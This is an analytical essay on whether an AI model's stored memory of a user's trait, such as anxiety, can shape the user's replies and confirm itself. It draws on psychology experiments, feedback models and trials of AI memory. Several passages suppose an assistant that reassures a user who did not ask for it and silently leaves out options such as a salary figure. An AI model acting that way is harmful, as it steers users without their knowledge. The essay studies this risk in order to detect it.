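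Validation may also help by itself. In a 2011 experiment by Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti, people did stressful arithmetic while an experimenter responded to how they said they felt. Those who heard that their feelings were understandable became less upset than those whose feelings the experimenter dismissed. Because the comparison was with dismissal, the result may reflect the harm of dismissal as much as the benefit of validation. An assistant that ignored a frightened user to avoid encouraging fear would risk that harm.

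In Medical Xpress' *New way to combat childhood anxiety* (2019), Lebowitz cautioned parents not to ignore the problem, because severe anxiety damages children and in some cases leads to suicide. An assistant that wrongly treats a calm user as anxious usually causes some irritation and perhaps a few worried messages, but one that wrongly treats a user in crisis as calm could do far more harm. A developer could reasonably accept many errors of the first kind to avoid one of the second, though this is a better reason to respond to signs of distress in the current conversation than to give the user a lasting label.

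More help from parents doesn't always go with more anxiety. Thirlwall and Creswell cite a study by Rubin and colleagues (2001) in which preschoolers whose parents were less controlling during a structured task behaved in a more inhibited way. Creswell and colleagues acknowledged that parents who step in to prevent distress may succeed if the child doesn't have an anxiety disorder. The finding of slightly calmer children in their anagram experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

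Research on self-verification suggests that some users who are sure they are calm may also push back against unwanted comfort, though the studies were about traits such as extraversion and likability. Comfort may be harder to reject than a wrong opinion, because rejecting it can seem rude and insisting "I'm not upset" can sound upset.

### Who is more likely to be affected?

People who are already prone to anxiety seem more likely to react with anxiety. In Thirlwall and Creswell's experiment, visible anxiety increased in children who started out more anxious, even though every mother received the same training. People's sense of control may also matter. *Parenting Characteristics among Adults With Social Anxiety*, a review, describes research in which children with anxiety disorders fared worse emotionally when they had both little autonomy and little sense of control over what happened to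 them.

People who react more strongly may also receive more accommodation. Hedrih (2026), in *Poor emotional regulation in anxious kids is linked to greater family accommodation*, describes a study of anxious children in which those who struggled to manage their emotions received more accommodation from their families. If assistants work similarly, the users who get the most reassurance would tend to be those who most easily come to rely on it. They may also need the most support.

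It is still hard to predict how a particular person will respond. Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, examined 39 characteristics of the families in the SPACE trial to see which predicted whether a child did better with SPACE or CBT. On the parents' ratings, CBT worked better when the parent had shown little negativity toward the child during a puzzle task. SPACE worked better when the parent had shown more negativity and the child also had higher levels of the hormone oxytocin. This suggests part of SPACE's benefit may come from replacing criticism with support, rather than from withdrawing reassurance.

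Children who by chance received the treatment the model predicted would suit them improved about 4.5 points more on their parents' ratings than the other children did (13.0 against 8.5). On the children's own ratings, the advantage was about one point and not statistically significant. Because the analysis covered so many characteristics and only 124 children, these patterns need to be replicated in other families before anyone relies on them. They also concern the choice between two treatments, so they are little help in predicting which users a reassuring reply would harm.

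### How closely do assistants resemble these cases?

The table rates how closely each possible assistant behavior resembles what people did in this research. A close match means the same process could plausibly occur with an assistant, not that anyone has found it there.

| What the assistant does | Nearest human case | Match | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the same worry again and again | A parent reassuring a child | Close | The question, the answer and the relief are much the same |
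| Reassures a user who hasn't asked | A parent reassuring a child | Loose | There may be no worry to relieve |
| Warns that news may be upsetting | Trigger warnings | Close | The person reads a short warning and then the material |
| Softens the news itself | Trigger warnings | Loose | A trigger warning leaves the material unchanged |
| Offers fewer options | Controlling mothers, help with a puzzle | Loose | The user can't see what is missing |
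| Suggests professional help | None of these studies | Loose | Nobody tested the suggestion by itself |

Repeated reassurance is the closest match, partly because an assistant is available at any hour and, unlike a parent, doesn't get tired of the question. But Maya didn't ask to be comforted about the job offer, so the cycle of asking and relief hadn't started. The unrequested reassurance would have to start it, perhaps by suggesting that there was something to worry about. The family studies provide little evidence on whether reassurance can start the cycle this way.

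The warnings studied are similar in form to an assistant's warnings but cover a narrower range of content. The meta-analysis included only warnings about material that might bring up past experiences and left out general ones such as film ratings, according to the National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*. An assistant's note that a contract clause looks alarming is milder than the warnings studied. It is also more personal if the assistant adds it because of what it has stored about the user, and nobody knows whether that makes it more or less upsetting.

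Leaving out options could matter, even though it only loosely resembles placing puzzle pieces for a resident. The resident can see someone placing the pieces and tell them to stop. If Maya doesn't know that the assistant left out the salary, she can't object or take the omission as a judgment of her ability.

A suggestion to see a therapist might make a calm user wonder what is wrong with her. For a user with an anxiety disorder, the same suggestion could be the opposite of accommodation, because therapies such as CBT ask people to face what they have been avoiding.

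## Why can the user's reply look like proof that the stored trait was right?

Suppose Maya answers the assistant's reassuring reply with a worried question about the probation clause. Her message looks like new evidence that she is anxious, but it is weaker evidence than it seems if the assistant misreads it or if the assistant's reply helped produce it.

Both problems concern the fourth link, in which the assistant takes the user's behavior as evidence for the trait. Nobody appears to have measured either with real users and a functioning memory system. The case for them rests on an experiment with people, a test of models with invented user profiles, the published design of one memory system, and some arithmetic.

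### One test performance, two opinions

People can find support for opposite expectations in the same behavior. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, showed Princeton students a film of a nine-year-old girl named Hannah and asked them to estimate her grade level in several subjects. Some students saw her in a bleak city schoolyard and read that her parents were a meat packer and a seamstress. Others saw her in a leafy suburb and read that her parents were a lawyer and a writer.

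Half of the students in each group made their estimates at this point, and they mostly put Hannah close to her actual grade, whichever film they had seen. The other half first watched her answer 25 test questions. This part of the film was the same for everyone, and the researchers had arranged for her to get some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right. Students who thought she came from a wealthy family then placed her above her grade, and those who thought she came from a poor one placed her below it.

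The test gave both groups the same information, yet their opinions ended up further apart. They also remembered the test differently.

| Students' estimates | Wealthy background | Poor background |
|---|---|---|
| Grade level of the test | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Easy questions she got right | 94% | 79% |
| Moderate questions she got right | 69% | 53% |
| Difficult questions she got right | 37% | 36% |

Students who expected Hannah to do well thought the test was harder, which excused her mistakes. Those who expected her to do badly thought it was easier, which made her correct answers less impressive.

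An assistant could explain away Maya's calm messages in a similar way. If she replies "Thanks, that's clear," it might record that the reassurance worked. It would then be counting both worried and calm replies as support for the entry, but if a worried reply makes it more likely that Maya is anxious, a calm reply has to make it less likely.

The experiment had only 15 students in each of these four groups, and it used a deliberately ambiguous performance. Darley and Gross expected clearer evidence to change people's minds. They wrote that someone who thinks a runner is slow would have to reconsider after watching the runner complete several four-minute miles. They doubted that evidence about personality is ever that clear, and one calm message from Maya could not rule out that she is an anxious person.

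Students also seemed less cautious about judging personality than ability. Hannah's background affected their ratings of her motivation, sociability and emotional maturity whether or not they had seen the test. A stored trait such as "anxious" is more like these traits than like a reading grade level.

### Models that read the same event differently

Stored text about a user can also change how a language model interprets emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must say what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy.

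The researchers added a profile to the system prompt that described the user as either someone with money and good connections or someone who faced financial and social barriers. Kevin isn't the user, so the profile should have made no difference. The researchers had dropped 9 of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably depend on a person's background.

Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 answered 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6% correctly.

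On a test of 33 questions, the gap between the two profiles was less than one question for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than two for DeepSeek-R1. Most of Claude's drop came from having any profile at all, much like the effect of the plain biography in Yildirim's experiment. Irrelevant facts about a user can therefore affect how a model reads a situation, but the effect of the particular facts was small.

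These profiles also described social position rather than temperament. A closer test would show models the message "Can you check the notice period again?" with and without an entry about anxiety, and ask them how worried the writer sounds.

### Giving a worried answer too much weight

Even an assistant that reads every message correctly can overestimate what it has learned, because the answer to a leading question partly reflects the question, as in the interview experiments described earlier.

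Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the assistant asks a neutral question about a job offer, 60% of anxious users and 20% of other users reply with a worry. The likelihood ratio of a worried reply is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, meaning that anxious users are three times as likely to give one. If the assistant instead asks "What is worrying you?", 90% of anxious users and 70% of the others name a worry, because the question asks for one. The ratio falls to 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29, so a worried reply is weaker evidence that the user is anxious.

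The assistant asks Maya the leading question four times, and she names a worry each time. The odds that she is anxious start at 0.25. Each answer multiplies them by 9/7, so after four answers they are about 0.68, a probability of 41%. An assistant that treats her answers as replies to a neutral question multiplies the odds by 3 each time and reaches 20.25, a probability of 95%.

| Worried replies to the leading question | Correct probability that Maya is anxious | Probability using the neutral question's ratio |
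|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 43% |
| 2 | 29% | 69% |
| 3 | 35% | 87% |
| 4 | 41% | 95% |

Counting users gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 users, 200 are anxious, and about 131 of them would name a worry all four times, as would about 192 of the 800 who aren't anxious. Most users with four worried replies on record would therefore not be anxious.

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent: once we know whether Maya is anxious, one reply doesn't help us predict another. That is unlikely if all four are about the same clause. In the extreme case, the last three replies would just repeat the first and add no evidence, so the correct probability would stay at 24%.

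A calm answer to the leading question would be much more informative. Only 10% of anxious users would give one, compared with 30% of the others, so it divides the odds that the user is anxious by 3. If Maya gave four worried answers and then a calm one, the probability that she is anxious would fall to about 19%, slightly below its starting value. A memory system that records her worries but not her calm replies would leave out the most useful evidence.

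### A simple model of the feedback

The calculation so far treats Maya's character as fixed and asks only how much the assistant should infer from her answers. A simple feedback model can show what happens when the stored trait also changes how she replies. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't describe any particular product. It uses six quantities:

- *s* is the anxiety score the assistant has stored for Maya.
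- *b* is the average user's score.
- *u* is how anxious Maya's reply would sound under neutral treatment.
- *r* is how anxious her reply actually sounds.
- *k* is the feedback strength, or how far her reply shifts for each point by which the stored score differs from the average.
- *L* is the share of the old score that the system keeps at each update.

Her reply, and the score that the system stores after reading it, are:

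*r* = *u* + *k*(*s* − *b*)

new *s* = *Ls* + (1 − *L*)*r*

Suppose scores run from 1 to 5 with an average of 3, and Maya is an average user. Because of the exam evening, her stored score is 5. If *k* is 0.5, the treatment she gets raises the score of her next reply from 3 to 4. If *L* is 0.9, the new stored score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4, or 4.9. The stored score was 2 points too high and is now 1.9 points too high.

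To see where this leads, let *d* be the distance between the stored score and the average, so that *d* = *s* − *b*. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

new *d* = [1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *k*)]*d* + (1 − *L*)(*u* − *b*)

For an average user, *u* equals *b* and the last term disappears. Each update then multiplies the error by the number in square brackets, which is below 1 whenever *k* and *L* are both below 1. The false label fades, but it may fade slowly. With *L* at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9 without feedback and 0.95 if *k* is 0.5. Half the error is gone after about 7 updates in the first case and about 14 in the second.

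If a user really is more anxious than average, the stored score can exaggerate how anxious they are. The score stops changing when the new *d* equals the old one, which happens when *d* = (*u* − *b*)/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, the score settles at twice the user's real distance from the average.

| Feedback strength *k* | Updates until half of a false label is gone (*L* = 0.9) | Where a real deviation settles |
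|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 7 | At its true size |
| 0.2 | About 8 | At 1.25 times its true size |
| 0.5 | About 14 | At twice its true size |
| 0.8 | About 34 | At 5 times its true size |
| 1 | Never | It keeps growing |

In this model, a stored entry that was partly true from the start is a more lasting problem than a wholly invented one, because moderate feedback can permanently exaggerate a real trait but can't sustain an invented one.

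The feedback could also be negative if a user pushes back against unwanted comfort. If *k* were −0.5, a false label would shrink by half after about 4 updates, and a real deviation would settle at two-thirds of its true size.

Nobody has measured *k* for an assistant. The anagram experiment described earlier allows a very rough estimate for parents and children. The two groups of parents differed by 2.4 points in the distress they expected, and their children's own ratings differed by 0.2 points in the opposite direction, which gives a *k* of about −0.1. The experiment was so small that a modest positive value would also fit the data.

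### A published system that averages this way

*PersonaVLM* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with an update rule of this kind. The assistant stores a score from 1 to 5 for each of five personality traits, including neuroticism, which covers proneness to worry. After each exchange, a model scores the user's latest message on all five traits, and the system averages these scores into the stored profile. The old profile's weight in the average, *L*, rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.9 by the fiftieth turn.

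Early messages therefore change the stored score more than later ones. If Maya's neuroticism score started at 3 and the model scored her first three messages at 5, her stored score would reach about 4.7. The same three messages after the fiftieth turn would raise it only to about 3.5. New messages can also correct an early mistake quickly, because the system still gives them a lot of weight.

But it disappears only if the system updates the profile. Nie and colleagues designed the system to skip the update when a message scores a neutral 3 on every trait. This keeps uninformative messages from diluting the profile, but it also keeps them from correcting it. If Maya spent the next week asking for help with spreadsheets, and the model scored every message as neutral, her neuroticism score would stay at 4.7.

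The model's instructions for replying are to adapt its tone to the user's personality, for example by reassuring users high in neuroticism. The separate instructions for scoring messages include a profile of the user and the recent conversation, which could help the model understand a message but could also bias its reading. They include no direction to allow for the effect of the assistant's own questions or reassurance on what the user wrote.

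Nie and colleagues tested the system on long conversations that another model had written in advance. The simulated users couldn't become more worried in response to the replies, so the tests provide no evidence about *k* or about whether the system makes anyone anxious.

### Four ways a false label can last

In the model, a false label about an average user fades only because new replies keep correcting it. The simplest way for the label to last is for the assistant never to revise the stored text, in which case *L* is 1 and Maya's later behavior makes no difference. Even a system that updates a score may keep old sentences. PersonaVLM only adds to its memories of facts and past events, so a note about Maya's anxiety could remain after her neuroticism score had fallen, though it would affect a reply only if the system retrieved it.

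Or the system might save only the episodes that fit the stored trait. Suppose Maya, like the average user, sounds worried in one message out of five. If the system updates her score after the worried message and ignores the four calm ones, the score will average only her worried messages. It would stay high even if the assistant's treatment had no effect on her.

The feedback could also be strong enough to sustain the label. When *k* is 1, every extra point in the stored score adds a full point to the score of Maya's next reply, so nothing pulls the stored score back down. When *k* is above 1, the error grows until the score reaches the end of the scale. Most expectancy effects are small, so a change that large in her behavior seems unlikely. But misreading her replies has the same effect in the equations as a change in her behavior. If each extra stored point made Maya's replies sound 0.4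 points more worried, and made the system score them another 0.3 points higher, the combined feedback strength would be 0.7. With *L* at 0.9, the error in a false label would then take about 23 updates to shrink by half.

Finally, Maya might come to think of herself as a worrier. That would raise *u* itself, so she would sound more anxious even under neutral treatment, and the stored score would settle above the average. The evidence for this kind of dispositional attribution is thin, but of the possible effects, it would do the most to make a false entry true.

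How long a slow correction takes depends on how often the system updates the score. Fourteen updates could take one evening if it updates after every message, but would take over three months if it updates once per conversation and Maya uses it once a week.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

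"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two ways a prediction rule might count as successful. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes that occur while it is in use, so retraining it on those outcomes would produce the same rule. A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule, used in its place, would have a lower error on the resulting outcomes.

One of their examples, a biased coin, shows the difference. In a version about users, with invented numbers, half of the users lean toward worried replies and half lean equally far the other way. Without any influence from predictions, users in the first group would send a worried reply 60% of the time. Their actual rate rises above 60% by one percentage point for every four points the prediction is above 50%. The table shows three possible predictions for this group. The error is the average squared difference between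 the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a worried reply and 0 for any other.

| Prediction | Predicted rate of worried replies | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate without any influence | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| The stable prediction | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| The prediction with the lowest error | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The stable prediction exactly matches what happens, so the outcome gives no reason to revise it. But it doesn't have the lowest possible error, and it is higher than the 60% that would have occurred without it. Its distance from 50% is the original 10 points divided by 1 − 0.25, the same formula that gives the settled score in the feedback model.

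The prediction with the lowest error is more extreme because it pushes people toward more extreme behavior, which is easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. Reducing that error would be a poor goal for Maya's assistant, which could achieve it by making her more consistently anxious.

A forecast can look faultless and still be useless. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always come very close to calibration, however the forecasts affect events. Calibration requires, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

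In one of Perdomo's examples, an event happens slightly more often than predicted if the forecast is 50% or lower, and slightly less often if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will be right on average, but the forecasts won't distinguish cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't. A forecast of 0% would have been far more accurate, because the event would then have happened only 1% of the time. Perdomo writes that someone who saw only the records might conclude that the forecaster has no influence and is "just a great predictor."

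### Why rising accuracy doesn't vindicate the memory

Suppose the assistant gets better at predicting how anxious Maya's messages will sound. It may have learned something about her, or the way it treats her may have made her behavior fit the entry. We can't tell which explanation is right from its prediction record.

Strong feedback makes a false label look accurate from the beginning. For an average user, the stored score differs from the next reply by (1 − *k*) times the label's error. If the label is 2 points too high, the gap is 2 points with no feedback, 1 point when *k* is 0.5, and 0.2 points when *k* is 0.9.

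The assistant's predictions can also become more accurate while the entry remains wrong. Suppose Maya would score 3.5 under neutral treatment, half a point above average, and her stored score is 5. With *k* at 0.5, her next reply scores 4.5, so the prediction is off by half a point. Over many updates, the stored score and her replies both settle at 4. The prediction error is then zero, but the stored score is still half a point higher than she would score under neutral treatment.

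The missing comparison, described earlier, is with the messages she would have sent without the entry. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) raises a similar objection to the framework in *Performative Prediction*. That framework compares prediction rules with each other but leaves out the case in which no rule is used, so the effect of using a rule is undefined.

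Removing the entry and watching how Maya's replies change could still miss a lasting effect on how she sees herself. If months of reassurance had convinced her that she was an anxious person, she might sound just as worried right after the assistant stopped using the entry. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to compare her with similar users whose assistants had never stored it.

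## Has the effect been shown with an AI system?

No published experiment appears to have shown the whole loop with a real user. Researchers have tested parts of it separately: how people choose when they think an AI has predicted their choice, how an assistant's memory affects users over days or weeks, and how people see themselves after a machine has described them.

### A choice that an AI had supposedly predicted

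*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, most of whom chose between taking one box and taking two. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained either $3 or nothing, depending on what an AI had supposedly predicted the person would do. The researchers told participants that the contents were already settled and that their choice couldn't change them.

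| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. But someone who trusts the AI might take only Box B, reasoning that it usually holds $3 for people who take it alone and is usually empty for people who take both. Philosophers call this Newcomb's problem, and they disagree about which choice is rational. Suppose a participant treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability *p*. Then Box B alone is worth 3*p* dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so Box B alone looks better when *p* is above two-thirds.

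In the first experiment, 41% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were about 43% and 15%. Combining the two, Naito and Shirado estimated that believing an AI had predicted their choice multiplied people's odds of taking only Box B (the number who did so divided by the number who didn't) by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. The odds roughly doubled in the first experiment and more than quadrupled in the second, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

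The title attributes this to faith in AI, which the results only partly support. Participants in the second experiment expected the AI, on average, to be right about 62% of the time. Those who took only Box B were not reliably more confident in the AI than those who took both. Some participants seem to have misunderstood the game. One expected the AI to see them as risk-averse and therefore "tried to do the opposite" by taking only Box B. But if the AI had predicted the cautious choice of taking both boxes, Box B would have been empty. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they feel their choice must match the one they expected to make.

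The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third experiment, participants read about situations such as a company deciding whether to offer someone a job based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. Participants gave up the extra option, such as the other interview, in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

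One version of the second experiment partly resembles Maya's case. Before choosing, some participants chatted with GPT-4.1, which asked about an expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret. The researchers instructed it to end by describing the participant's personality and claiming to know what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference to people's choices. Of those who had it, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who didn't. But each description came from the person's own answers instead of being assigned at random, so we can't tell from this experiment whether calling people cautious makes them choose more cautiously.

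### Did the AI's predictions fulfill themselves?

In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, so Box B was always full. For the other half, it always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The predictions never changed, but the share that were correct rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

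A simpler explanation is that players learned from their payoffs. A player who kept finding Box B empty earned nothing by taking it alone and could earn a dollar by taking both. Players would learn this whatever the reason the box was empty. In the empty-box group, the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round.

The full-box group is a better test of whether predictions make people more likely to choose what was predicted. If they did, more players in this group should have taken only Box B as the rounds went on, but the share stayed about the same. Based on the published averages, about 69% of choices in the empty-box group matched the prediction in the last round, compared with about 49% in the full-box group. The rise in accuracy came from the empty-box group, whose players had an ordinary reason to change their behavior.

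The prediction fulfilled itself in one sense. By predicting "both boxes", the AI caused Box B to be empty, and people learned from the empty box to take both. Merton's bank failed in a similar way, because a false belief changed the circumstances. But this process doesn't require people to trust AI, and participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout.

A group whose Box B was always empty for a reason unrelated to prediction would have separated learning from the influence of the AI. Naito and Shirado didn't include a random device because, they argued, it couldn't convey a steady expectation about a person without deceiving participants. But they deceived the AI groups anyway, since no AI was predicting anything.

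After repeated losses, 30.6% of the empty-box group still took only Box B, which learning alone doesn't easily explain. That is twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with a random device in the second experiment. But this compares people in their fifth round of one experiment with people making a single choice in another.

These experiments are mainly about how users behave when they believe an AI has foreseen their choice. The AI predicted an action rather than a trait, and it never treated anyone as a particular kind of person. Maya doesn't know that her assistant expects anything of her, so this process couldn't begin until she found out. The fourth experiment still illustrates the problem with judging a memory by its accuracy, because the predictions improved while the AI learned nothing about anyone.

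### Five days with an assistant that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, studied actual conversations with assistants. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking with an assistant about their relationships, including how to set boundaries and plan a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. The first kept nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a description based on the person's answers to a long questionnaire.

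Memory had no clear effect on self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can handle difficulties themselves. Participants rated statements such as "I can rely on my own abilities in difficult situations" on a five-point scale. The memory group ended 0.05 points lower than the group without memory (d = −0.09, or 0.09 standard deviations), with an uncertainty range from a drop of about 0.13 points to a rise of about 0.03. The questionnaire-based description made practically no difference. If months of reassurance made users doubt themselves, we would expect their self-efficacy scores to fall, but five days may be too short to see this.

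The memory group seemed to reveal slightly more about themselves. Another model counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. The count rose over the sessions in every group, but faster with memory. The difference in rate was small (d = 0.08 per session), but such differences accumulate over sessions. Averaged over the five days, the counts were 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without (d = 0.25), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052). The memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.

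This is modest evidence that memory can change what users write. The researchers reported the increase for opinions and personal experiences, not for feelings, so it doesn't show that memory makes users more anxious. People may also explain more to an assistant that can build on what they said the day before.

After the first session, people with either of the personalized assistants were less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary one. The assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet, so memory could not explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference may have come from its instructions, which told it to personalize its replies. An experiment on stored traits should therefore use the same instructions for everyone, so that their effect isn't mistaken for the effect of the trait.

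### Why this trial did not test a false label

The assistants in the DeepMind trial used what people had said about themselves. The researchers told the assistants not to speculate further, and they describe the trial as a test of stated rather than inferred attributes. Harm from mistaken inferences would be hard to find in a trial designed to avoid them.

Some people had an entry much like Maya's. The instructions for turning questionnaires into descriptions gave "often worries or feels stressed" as the plain-English version of a high neuroticism score. But these people had reported the trait themselves, so any worry they expressed later could mean only that the description was accurate. Since everyone had filled in the questionnaire, a fairer test might be to compare worried people whose assistant received the description with equally worried people whose assistant didn't. That would show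 whether an accurate label makes people more worried, but not whether a false one does.

The researchers also removed behavior that could have caused the effect. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, they noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they instructed it to avoid catastrophizing, projecting emotions onto the user, or raising the emotional pitch. An assistant projects an emotion onto a calm user if it starts reviewing her job offer by telling her that nerves are normal. The researchers had good reason to protect their participants, but the results don't show what an assistant without this instruction would have done.

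The paper describes the change as applying to all three groups, but the published prompts include the line only for the two personalized assistants. If the ordinary assistant lacked it, the personalized ones may have looked safer partly because of this extra safeguard.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called Day that inferred psychological profiles of real users and adapted its conversations to them. One profile described a person as self-sacrificing and in need of a companion who would validate their emotions and gently challenge their self-sacrifice. Day stored a trait and used it to guide how it treated the person, which are the first two links in behavioral confirmation. To find out whether such a profile makes people behave in a more self-sacrificing way, researchers would need to compare them with people who talked to the same chatbot after it had received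 a different profile.

### A month with and without memory

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer and larger trial that asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They mainly wanted to know what happens when an AI acts like a friend, so they altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. They also randomized whether it could see the user's earlier chats.

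Access to those chats had no detectable effect on users' social health or on their emotional health, a combined measure of anxiety, depression and general well-being. It didn't make the AI more likable or engaging, either. Users did notice the difference, rating the AI's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't. Memory also made them see the AI as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 3 points out of 100.

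The trial was precise enough to make a large average effect of memory on users' mental health unlikely. The estimated effect of friendliness on emotional health, for example, was zero, give or take about 0.05 standard deviations. But no users were deliberately mislabeled in the model's memory, and the model probably would not have described most of them as fragile. The average could also stay at zero if memory made a few users more anxious and helped a few others.

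Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people in the trial to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics. After a month, the first group's emotional health was slightly worse than the second's, by 0.06 standard deviations. This comparison may be more relevant to Maya than the one about memory, because an assistant that treats her as anxious might turn more of their conversations toward her feelings.

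The evidence that emotional conversations harm people is weak. People who talked about politics for a month seemed to improve compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, while those who talked about emotions hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues concluded that emotional conversations might deprive people of a benefit rather than harm them directly. Even this conclusion is tentative, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

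### When a machine tells people what they are like

People can also respond to a description of themselves, apart from any treatment based on it. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studies online advertisements chosen according to a person's browsing or shopping. Such an advertisement can act as a label even if it doesn't describe the person. For example, people who know that a company showed them an advertisement for an eco-friendly product because of their browsing history may conclude that they look like someone who cares about the environment.

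Across four studies, Summers and colleagues found that people adjusted their view of themselves to match the label a targeted ad implied. This change then affected what they intended to buy and other behavior related to the label. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people in one experiment felt more environmentally conscious after receiving an ad for a "green" product, but only if they knew they had received it because of their browsing history.

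The label also had to fit something the person had done. A wholly implausible label would therefore not affect Maya, but "anxious," the one her assistant stored, still could. She sent three worried messages before her exam, so the label might seem to her a fair description of her behavior, even if she is calm at most other times.

Positive labels may work better than negative ones. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* mentions an older experiment in which people who had donated money were more likely to donate again if someone had called them charitable. B&T's *Targeted ads impacting self esteem* reports that, according to Summers and colleagues, earlier research had found little effect from negative labels. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar difference in belief. The study gave 238 participants invented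 predictions about their future investing, either all positive or all negative. Those who received positive predictions rated them as more valid, personal and useful than the other group rated the negative ones. Lee did not measure behavior, but proposed a later experiment to test whether AI predictions become self-fulfilling.

People do sometimes accept unwelcome descriptions of how they feel. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues showed people readings from a skin sensor, described as measuring either stress or alertness. People tended to judge their own emotions in line with the description. Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave people with insomnia false reports of how well they had slept. Those given bad reports felt sleepier and less alert later in the day than those given good ones. The feedback in both studies described passing states, which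 people may accept more easily than an unflattering description of their character. Both studies also relied on self-reports, so some people may have just repeated the feedback they had received.

In all of these experiments, people knew how the machine had described them or could work it out. The descriptions therefore probably affected them through self-perception, meaning that people used them as evidence about who they were or how they felt. Maya hasn't seen her entry, so it can affect her only through the assistant's replies. It could affect her directly if she read it in the memory settings or if the assistant mentioned that she finds decisions stressful. A reply could also imply a label, as an advertisement does, if she knows that the assistant uses her history and wonders why it is being so gentle.

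### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of behavioral confirmation would need real users, randomly assigned labels and an assistant whose memory the researchers control. Comparing the four groups in the table would distinguish between the main explanations. The neutral line in the last two rows could be the irrelevant entry suggested earlier, about a project coordinator who enjoys films.

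| Group | What is in the assistant's memory | What the model sees when it writes a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | "User is anxious and needs reassurance" | The anxious label |
| Steady | "User is steady and makes decisions with confidence" | The steady label |
| Blank | A neutral line | The neutral line |
| Withheld | "User is anxious and needs reassurance" | The neutral line |

Because participants would be assigned at random, the anxious label would be false for many of them and true for some, in roughly the same proportions in each group. Beforehand, they would report how anxious they usually are and how sure they are of this. The second question is included because self-verification research suggests that people with a firm view of themselves are harder to influence. Participants would then have four or five conversations over about two weeks, on standard tasks such as reviewing a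 job offer. After each conversation, a separate step would update the memory.

As in the 1977 telephone experiment, judges would read only the user's messages, without knowing the label. If they rated users in the anxious group as more worried than users in the blank group, the label would have changed behavior. The steady group would show whether a positive label also has an effect, which the early experiments couldn't separate from that of a negative label. The judges would also rate the first message of each conversation separately. The user writes it before the assistant has asked anything that day, so a leading question in the same conversation can't have produced it.

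Users in the withheld group would get the same kind of replies as users in the blank group, so their messages should be similar. But the step that updates the memory would still receive the anxious label. If it recorded more anxiety in the withheld group than in the blank group, the system would be misreading ordinary messages, which is perceptual confirmation. If recorded anxiety rose even more in the anxious group, the extra increase would come from what its users wrote.

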